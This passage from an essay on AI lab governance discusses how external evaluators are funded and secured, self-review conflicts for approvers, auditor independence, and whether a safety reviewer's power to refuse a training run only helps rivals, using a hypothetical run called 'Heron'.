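Funding for evaluators is another difficulty. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consultancy, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may lose work if a model is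 delayed. If every large developer paid into a shared fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, evaluators would not have to fear losing a particular client.

Giving evaluators access also creates security risks. In August, METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. A key to Anthropic's internal systems would be far more valuable to attackers. Evaluators with employee-level access therefore need the same security as employees.

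### Why approvers shouldn't audit their own decisions

Embedded evaluators have knowledge and some independence, but giving them a veto could make it harder for them to investigate later failures impartially. Suppose METR approved Heron's pretraining and a thief then stole the weights. If METR also investigated the theft, it would have to decide whether its own approval had been careless. Even an honest reviewer would find it easier to conclude that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Accountants call this a self-review threat, which is why they generally may not audit accounts they helped to prepare.

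An evaluator who has approved a training run has a reason to interpret the next worrying result generously, and one who advised on the safeguards has a reason to rate them highly. If something later goes wrong, the company can also point to the evaluator's signature, so both end up defending the same decision.

A company can avoid this by dividing the work. One organisation could test Heron's security and report the result, a board committee could decide, and a different organisation could later examine both the test and the decision. That gives the committee expert evidence without making the expert responsible for the decision. An evaluator could also have a narrow power to stop a run when a test fails, provided someone else later reviews how it used that power.

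Few organisations can do this work, so they will deal with one another repeatedly, and people will move between them and the labs. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone who moves between industry and auditing, and standard contracts that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These rules would at first reduce the number of available auditors, so a company might reasonably begin with separate teams and move to separate organisations as more become available.

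### Would refusing only help a rival?

When Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause rule, it argued that less careful rivals might not wait. The same objection applies to every approver inside a company. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticized both the rule change and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If that comment were literally true, no leading company could accept a refusal that made it lose the lead.

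Amodei gives a more moderate version. He thinks a company can get others to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that this works best when the company is ahead but still works to some extent when it is behind. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is one executive's account of his own strategy. But if he is right, giving a reviewer real power to refuse would be a good practice to compete on, and the company would lose the benefit if it overruled the reviewer whenever refusing became expensive.

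The average delay from having a veto is also much shorter than the delay when a reviewer uses it. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by 13 weeks, and its reviewer holds up one in ten large runs for four weeks. A refusal uses up almost a third of the lead, but the average delay is less than three days a run. The company can reduce the average delay further by starting reviews early.

Rivals' plans matter less to the decision when the danger is local, such as the theft of Heron, than when the danger is public misuse of an ability that a rival is about to sell anyway. A reviewer who refuses should therefore say which danger the refusal is meant to prevent.

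Common rules would help with the dangers that rivals share. The six companies in the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could all promise that a board committee must approve their largest training runs. Each would then know the others faced a similar delay. Such a promise wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei opposes a general halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He does support coordination with China and applauds a new incident hotline, though it only provides notification.

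Until such rules exist, the people who judge whether a run is safe shouldn't also have to assess the competition. A safety group can say that Heron isn't ready without estimating how far behind rivals are. If executives think waiting would be more dangerous, they can ask the board to overrule the group, explaining in writing which rival they mean and what evidence they have.
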